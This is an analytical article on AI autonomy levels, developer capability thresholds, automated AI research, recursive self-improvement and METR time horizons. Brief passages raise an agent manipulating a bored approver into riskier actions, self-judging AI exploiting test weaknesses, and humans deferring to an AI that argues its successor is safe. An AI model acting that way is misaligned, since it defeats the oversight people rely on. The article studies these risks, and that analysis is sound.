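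Feng and colleagues place Microsoft Copilot at level 1, OpenAI's Operator at level 2, where the user is a collaborator, and the coding agent Devin at level 4. They see few good reasons to build a level 5 agent. One might make sense, for example, in a closed simulation where its actions can't affect the outside world, or for a task so complex that a person who stepped in would make the result worse.

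They also propose autonomy certificates. A developer would give an outside body a working agent and evidence that it never exceeds a certain level. The body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate, which would cover only that agent with those tools in that environment. If the developer later gave the agent access to a database, the certificate would need renewing.

In one test they sketch for this purpose, the agent first works alone. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it is at level 5. If not, a standby user starts granting approvals, then giving advice, and so on down the scale until the agent reaches the threshold. The level therefore depends on the threshold. An agent that completes 85% of tasks alone and 95% with approvals is at level 5 if the threshold is 80%, and at level 4 if it is 90%.

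The test also conflates design decisions with capability, which Feng and colleagues want to keep apart. An agent gets a lower level if it doesn't finish a task alone, whether because its developers built it to wait for approval or because it isn't good enough. Logs of the user's actions would help distinguish the two cases by showing whether the user approved a correct plan or repaired a wrong one.

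### What an agent can do and what it may do

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), all at ExxonMobil, avoid the confusion by using two scales. They compare an agent to an employee who knows how to do a job but still needs a manager's approval.

| Level | Capability (C): what the agent can do | Permission (A): what it may do | The person's part |
|---|---|---|---|
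| 1 | Return a result when called, such as labels for a picture | Single tasks, when a person calls it | "Hands on" |
| 2 | Reason about a problem and advise | Recommend; people carry out every action | "Instructions on" |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a defined task | Act in several steps, with approval, a way to undo the action or a way to limit the harm | "Eyes on" |
| 4 | Work out and complete an open-ended job from a goal | Act within limits fixed in advance, even irreversibly | "Mind on" |
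| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitor it and adapt | Make decisions under a policy people have set | "Mind off" |

Reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which determines the highest permission level it can have, so a C3 agent can have at most A3. They then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable. If it isn't, they go down a level and ask again. If the risk is still too high at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

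Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Each of its component agents is at C3, but together they can trace a gap to its cause and start a repair, which makes the whole system C4. The company holds it at A3 because a bad repair can corrupt other data. The second system helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is at C3 but may only give advice (A2), because installing the wrong equipment down a well is hard to undo.

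These cases show that a company can apply the two scales, but Zheng and colleagues report no error rates for different permission levels, so it is unclear whether the restrictions prevented any accidents.

The ceiling is also too strict for some of the least capable systems. A program that updates a website's copyright year needs very little capability and no supervision. At C1, however, it is allowed no more than A1, so a person would have to start it every January. Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may have more freedom if its task is tightly limited, but their table includes no such exception. Feng and colleagues' scale handles this case better because it sets no minimum capability for any level.

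### One coding agent at six levels of freedom

Suppose an online shop is charging some customers twice, and it has a coding agent that can find the cause, change the code and test the result when told to stop the double charges. That fits C4, where Zheng and colleagues place some of the most advanced coding tools. The table below shows ways a programmer at the shop could use the agent, and the last column gives the least permission the agent would need for each.

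| Arrangement | User's role | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| She looks for the fault and calls the agent to explain a function | Operator (1) | A1 |
| The agent finds the fault and drafts a fix, which she puts in herself | Operator (1) | A2 |
| They divide the work, and she can take over any file | Collaborator (2) | A3 |
| The agent does all the coding but asks how the shop handles partial refunds | Consultant (3) | A3 |
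| The agent works on a separate copy of the code and asks her only before release | Approver (4) | A3 |
| The agent releases the fix within agreed limits and calls her only if it gets stuck | Approver (4) | A4 |

The model is the same in every row. Someone at the firm can move it from A3 to A4 by switching off one approval, and can move it back the next day by switching the approval on again.

The two scales also divide the arrangements differently. Feng and colleagues group the last two rows together because the programmer is an approver in both. Zheng and colleagues separate them because in the last row nobody checks the fix before it reaches customers. In rows three to five, the programmer's role changes twice on Feng and colleagues' scale, while the permission stays at A3 on Zheng and colleagues' scale.

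A seventh arrangement would let the agent look for faults by itself and release fixes under company policy, while staff could only read its log or switch it off. The programmer would be an observer, and the agent would need A5. Zheng and colleagues' method rules this out for a C4 agent, however small the shop thinks the risk is.

The programmer's role in practice may not match her role on paper. If the agent asks for approval 40 times a day and she spends six minutes on each request, checking takes four hours. At ten seconds per request it takes less than seven minutes, but the agent works almost unchecked. Feng and colleagues call this rubber stamping and count it among the open problems at level 4. They also worry that an agent with goals of its own could exploit a bored user by gradually getting her to approve riskier actions.

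Whether an action is reversible depends on where the agent takes it. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent's saved changes, which people can undo, with commands that control a chemical plant. The shop can undo changes to its code, but if a faulty fix goes live and charges a thousand customers three times, restoring the old code doesn't refund them.

### The case for the driving comparison

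People who borrow the driving levels usually want a shared vocabulary. Eliot wanted one for legal software because vendors could otherwise exaggerate what their AI did. He called J3016 a "gold standard" and adapted it into seven levels for legal reasoning. Other researchers had already proposed similar levels for medical robots, where the top level is a robot surgeon that performs whole operations alone.

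Cloud Security Alliance's *Levels of Autonomy* argues that a shared set of levels would make it easier to match safeguards to AI agents. A level 2 car doesn't need the same testing as a level 4 car, and drones face stricter requirements when they fly themselves over a crowded city. Companies are deploying agents with very different degrees of autonomy, but they have no common words for the differences.

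*Levels of Autonomy*, a post on the blog AGI Friday, applies the difference between driving levels 2 and 3 to other work. At level 2, a writer considers every word as the AI offers it. At level 3, she reads the finished text before publishing it but doesn't supervise the writing.

The blog's author uses AI freely for programming but opposes going above level 2 for writing. The levels let a writer state that position in a sentence, which is an advantage over arguing for or against "AI" as a whole.

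The most developed case is about legal responsibility. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy paper from the European think tank Interface, starts from British law on automated vehicles. When a car is driving itself, the law protects the person inside from liability for how it drives, but the manufacturer or software developer can be liable. Insurers pay victims promptly and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. Interface proposes that liability for agents likewise move from users to developers as users lose control.

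This could also influence how developers design agents. If they were liable for more of the harm done by a level 5 agent, they would have a reason to sell agents that ask before spending money.

Interface is inconsistent about when responsibility should start to shift from users to developers. Its summary says this shift starts at level 3, but its main text keeps users responsible through level 3 and shifts responsibility at level 4. It is therefore unclear whether developers would share responsibility for harm caused by a level 3 agent. Interface also notes that people might choose highly autonomous agents to escape blame, and says both users and developers should keep some responsibility.

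The British law was also untested when Interface published its paper in April 2025. No self-driving cars were in use under it, so nobody could say whether it would compensate victims quickly or encourage safer designs.

### Where agents differ from cars

Driving is a bounded task whose parts J3016 can list. It's much harder to list the parts of "run my online shop". The boundary is unclear even within one profession. Eliot considered defining legal reasoning as whatever lawyers do, but lawyers also do work that isn't legal reasoning, such as adding up their billable hours. Without a list of parts, nobody can say when an agent does the whole task, so the top level has no clear meaning.

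Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the driving analogy only for autonomy, with grades adapted from J3016. A grade 3 agent does most tasks by itself but relies on a person for critical decisions, and a grade 4 agent does everything itself in certain circumstances. They separately rate the agent's generality, the complexity of its goals and its power to affect its surroundings, so the autonomy grade doesn't have to show how broad the agent's task is.

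The operational design domain is the part of J3016 that agent scales most need to copy. Eliot valued it because it lets a system be autonomous in only part of a field. Neither of the two agent scales requires a level to state its domain, though Feng and colleagues' certificates would be tied to one environment. A firm could define the domain of its coding agent by listing the code and tests it covers and ruling out access to customers' card details.

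An agent's operating domain would be less stable than a motorway, which usually has the same lanes from one week to the next. Within a day, a colleague can connect the agent to the payment system or a website can change its layout. The agent may not recognise that it has left its domain, whereas a level 4 car has to recognise when this happens.

J3016 also assigns the fallback to either the person or the car, but with agents, often nobody has that duty. Interface leaves open what the equivalent of a takeover alert should be. For example, an agent that gets stuck at 2 a.m. may send a message that nobody reads until 9 a.m.

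In one respect this is easier for agents than for cars, because a coding agent working on a separate copy of the code can wait seven hours for an answer, unlike a car at 110 km/h. Pausing is less safe once the agent has started to change something that people are using. If it stops halfway through moving customer records to a new database, some records may be in the old database and some in the new one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots, notes that an immediate stop can also be dangerous for machines that are balancing or carrying a load. It calls the driving analogy "informative but incomplete", partly for this reason.

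Some AI scales also differ from the driving levels in how a system gets its level. Carmakers assign driving levels by design, and Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy in the same way. Permission levels are also decisions, since a company can declare that its agent will work without approval. The comparison with driving holds well for these scales. It fails for scales such as Google DeepMind's performance levels, where testers have to find out how good a system is, for example whether it is better than 90% of programmers.

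Software can also spread faster than cars. A taxi company that wants to double its service has to buy cars, and may need permits and maps for each new city. An AI company can offer a new agent to all its customers on the same day. Carmakers also send software updates to whole fleets, but these updates don't increase the number of cars in service.

An AI agent can reach many users faster than a robotaxi fleet can grow, so its mistakes can add up faster. Suppose an agent and a robotaxi each make a serious error once in 1,000 jobs. A company with 100 taxis, each making 20 trips a day, would average two serious errors a day. If 10,000 firms each give the agent ten jobs on the day it is released, it would average 100 that day. Those errors may also have the same cause, since every firm is using the same model. The developer can withdraw the agent as quickly as it was released, but only after somebody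 notices the problem.

### What carries over

Levels 2 and 3 of driving automation differ in who has to watch and who has to step in. Those two questions are the most useful thing to take from driving, and they can be asked about an agent without giving it a numbered level. In the shop, if the agent must ask before each release, the programmer has to read the fix. If it may release fixes by itself, someone else has to notice when customers start to complain, and the firm should decide beforehand who that is.

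Bainbridge's 1983 warning about people who monitor machines also applies to people who monitor agents. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Someone who spends all day approving an agent's requests has such a job, although she has more time to consider each request than a driver has to react.

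Driverless taxis arrived years later than companies promised, but that delay can't be used to forecast how soon AI agents will become dependable. The promises are a biased sample from one industry, and much of the delay was in expanding fleets and service areas, which matters less for software. A coding agent can also fail a test a thousand times overnight without hurting anyone.

Some of these differences could instead slow the progress of agents. A car has one task to master, while agents have an open-ended list. A car company can also choose a sunny suburb with wide roads for its first service, whereas an office agent has to handle whatever its users ask. Nobody knows how these differences balance out, so we can't reliably use the eight years between Sergey Brin's forecast and Waymo's public service to estimate how long agents will take.

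The driving comparison is still useful for one warning, which is that demonstrations of self-driving cars, and so far of OpenAI's agents, have been a poor guide to when people could depend on the technology.

### Objections to a single ladder

Some critics reject autonomy levels altogether, for cars and agents alike. The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed many military studies of autonomy levels for *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) and found them "counter-productive". In a presentation of its findings, the board recommended that the Department of Defense "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy".

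It raised three objections to levels. Levels draw designers' attention to the computer instead of to how the computer and its operator work together. They wrongly suggest that machine intelligence comes in separate steps. They also suggest that a vehicle can stay at one level for a whole mission, but a military drone might take off by itself, leave every decision about a target to a person, and fly home automatically if it loses contact, so no single level describes the whole flight.

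The Defense Science Board thought the armed forces were making too little use of proven autonomous functions such as automatic landing. Instead of levels, it wanted designers to state which decisions belong to the person and which to the computer, and how this division changes between phases of a mission and between ranks.

The newer scales address some of these complaints. Feng and colleagues' levels describe the relationship between user and agent, so the first complaint applies less to them. The third is easily met by giving each task its own level. Zheng and colleagues allow for this, saying that individual workflows in their advisory system could move up to A3 while the rest stay at A2. With enough tasks, though, the result is a list of who does what, which is close to what the Defense Science Board asked for.

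Experiments partly support the use of levels. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* studied people controlling a changing situation with different amounts of computer help. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer produced the options together than when either did so alone. When the computer chose between options, people had less work and understood the situation better, but performance improved only slightly. Because the division of work has measurable effects, designers benefit from having names for the different arrangements. The results also support the critics, because a ladder of levels wouldn't lead someone to expect worse performance in the middle, where the person and the computer share a job.

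The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman made a different objection in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which is that a ladder implies people lose control as automation increases. He put automation and human control on separate axes and argued that designers should often aim for high levels of both. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer decides what to photograph and when, and can delete the picture. An airbag is also highly automated, but it gives people almost no control because it has to act too quickly for them to intervene.

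Defenders of ladders can reply that the camera and the photographer control different parts of the job. Rated separately, focusing is highly automated and framing isn't automated at all, so neither rating conflicts with a ladder. This reply works for the camera but less well for an agent, because the same action can be automatic and still easy to control. The shop's agent could release fixes without asking while the programmer has a live view of its work, a pause button and a way to undo each change.

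That arrangement is hard to place on Feng and colleagues' scale. The agent rarely asks its user for anything, which fits level 4, but she can take over at any time, which is a feature of level 2. Their levels combine how often an agent needs its user with how much she can intervene when she wants to. Developers can choose these separately, and a user who cares about safety may well want an agent that seldom interrupts her and that she can always stop.

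In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani defends a single scale on practical grounds. His six levels combine how independently an agent works with how many agents the system coordinates. He argues that one number can cover both because coordination only becomes important near the top of the scale. Programmers first steer an agent closely, then hand it whole tasks and check the results, and finally step in only when something goes wrong among many agents.

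That is a fair description of how the habits of many programmers might develop, and it's easier to remember than a chart with two axes. It is less useful to a firm deciding what its agent may do overnight. The firm needs to know which actions the agent can take without asking, whether anyone can undo them, and who will be available to supervise it.

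## Levels that developers say their models have reached

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a written policy for deciding how dangerous a new model is. The policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the company must use stronger safeguards. In 2026 both companies also announced how much of their own research AI could do. The time between two of these announcements may not be a reliable measure of progress, because the company that builds the model also defines the level and decides whether the model has reached it.

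### High and Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of danger it tracks. A model reaches High if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and Critical if it could create new ones. The table summarises the cybersecurity thresholds in the April 2025 version. A model reaches a threshold if it meets either condition listed for that threshold.

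| Threshold | What the model could do | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the search for flaws that attackers can use | Before release |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | During development as well |

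A model rated High might let a small gang attack as many companies as a large one can now, while one rated Critical might break into systems that the best human teams have failed to breach.

To judge which level a model has reached, testers give it hacking puzzles, let it attack simulated company networks and ask outside specialists to probe it. A model that fails the easier tests is probably below the threshold. Success is harder to interpret because simulated networks often have nobody defending them.

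GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company did so as a precaution, in the model's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) on 5 February 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was Critical, and on 1 September it classified Astra as its first Critical model.

The two designations are about seven months apart, but a precautionary designation doesn't show when a model crossed a threshold. If GPT-5.3-Codex fell short of High and a later model reached it in May, the step to Critical took about four months. If an earlier model had reached High unnoticed in November 2025, the step took about ten. The seven-month interval also shortens to six if the step ends at the August statement instead of the September designation.

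A company's doubts also depend on how hard its tests are. Once a model passes them all, the company has little evidence that the model falls short of the next threshold. A company with easier tests reaches this point sooner, so it may declare a level earlier than a rival with an equally capable model. Declaring a level as a precaution is sensible when the alternative is releasing a model without enough protection, but it makes the date of the declaration a poor record of when the model's abilities changed.

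Developers also change their definitions of the levels. Before April 2025, OpenAI's framework had four levels, from Low to Critical, and defined High cyber capability differently. The time between reaching two levels means little unless the developer used the same version of its framework for both.

### Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it several times since. In the first version, which used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because the model might help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not fully kept its promise. Anthropic replied that its policy contained capability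 thresholds for ASL-4. Those thresholds lacked the detailed warning-sign tests included in the original promise.

A spokesperson also told Obsolete that an October 2024 revision had changed how the standards worked, and that the levels now corresponded to increasingly strict safety measures. Two people could therefore give different dates for when Anthropic reached "level 3" and both be right, if one meant a model and the other meant its safeguards.

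Anthropic defines its newer thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, by the weapons a model could help people make and use. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic harm. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as the Covid-19 pandemic. The people a CB-2 model would help may already be experts, so a model can be useful to them without reaching CB-2.

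The evidence includes tests of knowledge, expert reviews of a model's advice, and trials that compare people working with and without the model. Nobody can responsibly test the final step, so the company has to infer from safer tasks whether a real attempt would succeed.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, which also requires help with new and far more destructive weapons. Because those weapons don't exist, the decision rests partly on expert judgement.

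Anthropic's concern about novices in May 2025 was close to what CB-1 now covers. More than a year later, Anthropic still assessed its most capable model as below CB-2. OpenAI's cybersecurity rating for its models rose from High to Critical in seven months. The two companies drew these thresholds for different dangers, and nobody has measured the distance between them, so the difference in timing doesn't show that AI improves faster at hacking than at biology.

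### How much research Claude leads

Anthropic also rates how far AI has automated the company's research and development. Its AL levels describe how people and its model Claude divide a piece of work. At AL4, Claude "leads" the work under human supervision. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August.

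Leading a research project is different from writing most of the code. Suppose a researcher wants to find out why a model forgets instructions in long conversations. If she designs the experiments and Claude writes all the code, a natural reading is that she leads. Claude leads if it chooses the experiments and interprets the results while she checks its conclusions.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which creates a risk of bias. For example, if Claude led 15% of the work and the rater wrongly rated one in eight of the remaining pieces as AL4, the reported share would be about 26%. But a rater that made the same proportion of mistakes in February would have reported more than 12% then, so a constant error of that size can't explain the rise. The rater could still have made more mistakes in August, when more of the work may have been close to the line between levels.

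A share like this can also rise without people leading any less work. If a team has 100 projects led by people and one led by Claude, Claude leads just under 1% of them. If Claude then becomes cheap enough to lead 34 extra projects that nobody had time for, it leads 35 of 135, or 26%, and people still lead the same 100. The extra projects may be valuable, but Claude hasn't taken over a quarter of the researchers' earlier work.

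If much of the work was just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved a lot of it up to AL4 at once, so the jump from 1% to 26% doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times better at research.

Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation data to forecast that Claude would be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this forecast in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and thinks other methods support it. However, researchers have good reason to hand over the easiest work first, so the remaining work may be harder to automate than the first 25%.

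### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities.

OpenAI also reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. This is consistent with the definition, which allows for human direction, and human interns also need help. But the word "intern" could lead readers to expect that an agent can work unsupervised for two days, which is optimistic if most successful tasks of a single working day needed someone to step in.

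It would help to know what kind of intervention the tasks needed, because a count gives every intervention equal weight. Approving a request for more computing power takes a minute and requires little skill, while noticing that an experiment measures the wrong thing can take a senior researcher all afternoon and may be the most important contribution to the project.

OpenAI had set itself a deadline of September 2026 for the intern, chosen the definition and made the measurements. Meeting a public target on time is some evidence of progress, since the company could have missed it, but a loose definition makes a target easier to meet. The next goal, set for March 2028, is an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That would be close to the Innovators stage on OpenAI's scale.

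Anthropic's figure and OpenAI's milestone can't be compared directly, because Anthropic reports the share of work its model leads, while OpenAI reports whether its system can do a certain kind of task. An AI could qualify as an intern but lead only 5% of a company's research, for instance because the company's researchers preferred to do the work themselves.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

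AI might improve faster if it does more of the research, but the share of the work it does doesn't show how much faster. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic trying to find out. It had access to scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and about 15 interviews with staff.

In its report of 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own benchmark index showed 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement was less certain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

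METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of it to AI, though it called that share very uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. This is consistent with Anthropic's earlier finding that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its progress. At the top of the confidence interval, the same calculation gives about 2.4, which would contradict that finding.

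Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and the policy and concluded that the company already seemed to have crossed that threshold. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he promised a report from Anthropic on its pace of progress and where it stood against the policy.

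Anthropic's published estimates had been lower. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, and the Haiku 5.5 card put it at 1.7 times. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher than Haiku's because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October. The rise in the figures therefore may not mean that the pace was increasing from month to month. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at public models could still argue that there had been one jump, with Claude Mythos, and no change in the underlying rate.

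Anthropic's staff thought AI helped them far more than that. In informal polls, people using the best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into them and partly because individual productivity isn't the same as a company's progress. If half the time on a project goes to work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half to waiting for experiments, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

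The benchmark figure is also uncertain. The index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate overall improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. But the estimate would understate future progress if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but its view had changed several times during the investigation and it wasn't confident in that conclusion.

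METR's evidence is stronger than Anthropic's self-rating because outsiders examined the data and reached their own conclusions. But METR depended on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic could remove non-public information from the report. It took out most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Kahn adds that METR couldn't assess how Anthropic divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, or publish the company's own view of its progress on basic algorithms.

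McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern, especially for a company whose chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR takes no payment from the companies it works with, though they give it free access to models. Mowshowitz says its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding.

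METR had already questioned Anthropic's reporting twice. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's May review originally concluded that the report did not adequately support this argument (METR, 2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied heavily on private evidence, including a staff survey. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

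Other companies' claims have had less outside scrutiny. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warns in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy information that companies choose to release. New transparency laws don't focus on automated AI research. Standard benchmarks can't fill this gap. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun the code and data behind a published paper and get the same results, rose from about 20% to near the maximum in fifteen months. But Anthropic says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development.

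### Five levels of self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, AI helps build a better AI, which then helps build the next one. *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 preprint by Duan and colleagues, divides this process into five levels. The researchers work at ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes the levels. The example on the right is invented.

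| Level | What the AI does | A model that often misreads tables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out improvements that people have designed | It retrains on tables that engineers chose |
| 2 | Chooses how to improve itself | It decides whether to retrain or to use a separate tool for tables |
| 3 and 4 | Works out what information or experience it needs, and adapts after release | It notices that it fails on scanned invoices and collects more of them |
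| 5 | Keeps improving the method of improvement | It finds that its search for weaknesses misses rare errors, and changes how it and its successors search |

At every level, the improvement has to last beyond one task and carry over to later systems. A chatbot that corrects a wrong answer but makes the same mistake the next day hasn't improved itself in this sense.

The researchers give no timetable in the preprint and expect progress to differ by field. Software is the easiest case because a program can often test its own changes, while robotics and scientific discovery face greater obstacles. The researchers also acknowledge that self-improvement may need huge amounts of computing power and human supervision, and that it is pointless if building and testing a new model costs more than the improvement is worth.

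Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* discusses the levels alongside an earlier experiment by a different group. In *A-Evolve-Training* (2026), an AI system handled the post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text, of a language model with 30 billion parameters. The system ran four rounds without human help, tried different techniques and used the results to plan its next experiments. It finished within one point of the best human entry on the benchmark.

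The system also revised its own rules for what counted as evidence, in ways its operators would not have prescribed. This partly resembles level 5, but people chose the model and the benchmark and limited the options the system could explore. *A-Evolve-Training* presents the result as one success on one model, and says it doesn't show that recursive self-improvement is solved or close to solved. A result on one benchmark also doesn't show how well the method would work on the much larger models that leading companies train.

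Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI "magically" producing better and better AI by itself was nonsense. He pointed out that computer systems have refined themselves through feedback for decades. He thinks true self-improvement would require an AI to do the research for its successor, improve its own hardware and test the result exhaustively in the real world.

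Bentley's hardware condition seems too strict. Anthropic's researchers improve their models with chips that other companies make, and METR found that the company had sped up without faster growth in training compute. His point about testing is more serious. An AI that judges its own progress may learn to exploit weaknesses in the test instead of getting better, and if this behavior carries over to each new generation, scores can rise without the models improving.

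Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, thinks the preprint could help developers and policymakers understand the difficulties, though it isn't a practical road map. She also doubts there will be an obvious "last" model built by people, because the preprint describes a gradual handover of responsibility.

Researchers disagree about how much people can help before a process no longer counts as recursive self-improvement. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes a working group at the research organisation FAR.AI whose members suggested very different conditions. The essay considers whether the term still applies if people only supply hardware and approve each step, while AI does the rest. People could end up approving steps without really checking them. Judges already tend to defer to simple software that labels a defendant high-risk, so researchers may find it even harder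 to overrule a very capable AI that argues its successor is safe. The same worry applies to the human supervision in Anthropic's AL4.

A system can also be at several of the five levels at once. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) places its own system for robots at the first three and does not claim the fifth. The system improves only the skills stored outside its underlying model, which never changes. This is probably less than readers would expect if they take self-improvement to mean that a model rewrites itself.

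*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) uses a stricter scale, with four levels that rank the evidence for a claim. At L0, a system adapts during one task. At L1, it keeps the gain for later attempts, and at L2, it also changes how it learns and keeps using the new method. L3 requires a controlled experiment showing that the new method improves later learning. The scale records human involvement separately, so a system doesn't get a higher level just because its developers stopped checking it.

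To show that A-Evolve-Training's revised rules reach L3, researchers could start two copies from the same model, give both the same computing power, and let only one use the new rules. If that copy improved more over repeated trials, the extra improvement would be attributable to the rules. The experiment would be affordable with a small model, but could require several full training runs of one of the largest models.

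## How fast models advance on continuous measures

A model moves up a level only when it crosses a threshold, so it can improve for months without changing level. Continuous measures record that improvement. Two of them cover most leading models: METR's time horizon and an index that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the task.

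METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates.

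The model then tries each task six times in a harness, and METR checks the runs for cheating. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the task takes humans. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the curve uses the logarithm of that time, so the step from one hour to two counts the same as the step from ten hours to twenty. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

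A model's 50% and 80% time horizons can be far apart. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were a 50% success rate on tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% success rate on tasks lasting only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. On a logistic curve through those two points, the odds of success fall by about a third each time the task doubles in length. Opus 4.5 would therefore finish about 71% of one-hour tasks, 43% of eight-hour tasks and 30% of twenty-hour tasks.

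METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new results, corrects several common misreadings. An eight-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each take one. The human times are based on a capable newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, and someone who already knew the project would need less time.

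The time horizon does not apply to all work, since it is measured on tasks that have clear instructions and that a computer can score. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR examined other fields, including self-driving and computer use, with less reliable data. It found similar exponential trends, but the length of the horizon differed greatly between fields.

### From three minutes to a working week

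| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
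| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | Newer set of tasks |

The first five rows are from January 2026, when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. In March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made some recent models look up to 20% better than they were, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable. The last row comes from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human completion times for these tasks are estimates.

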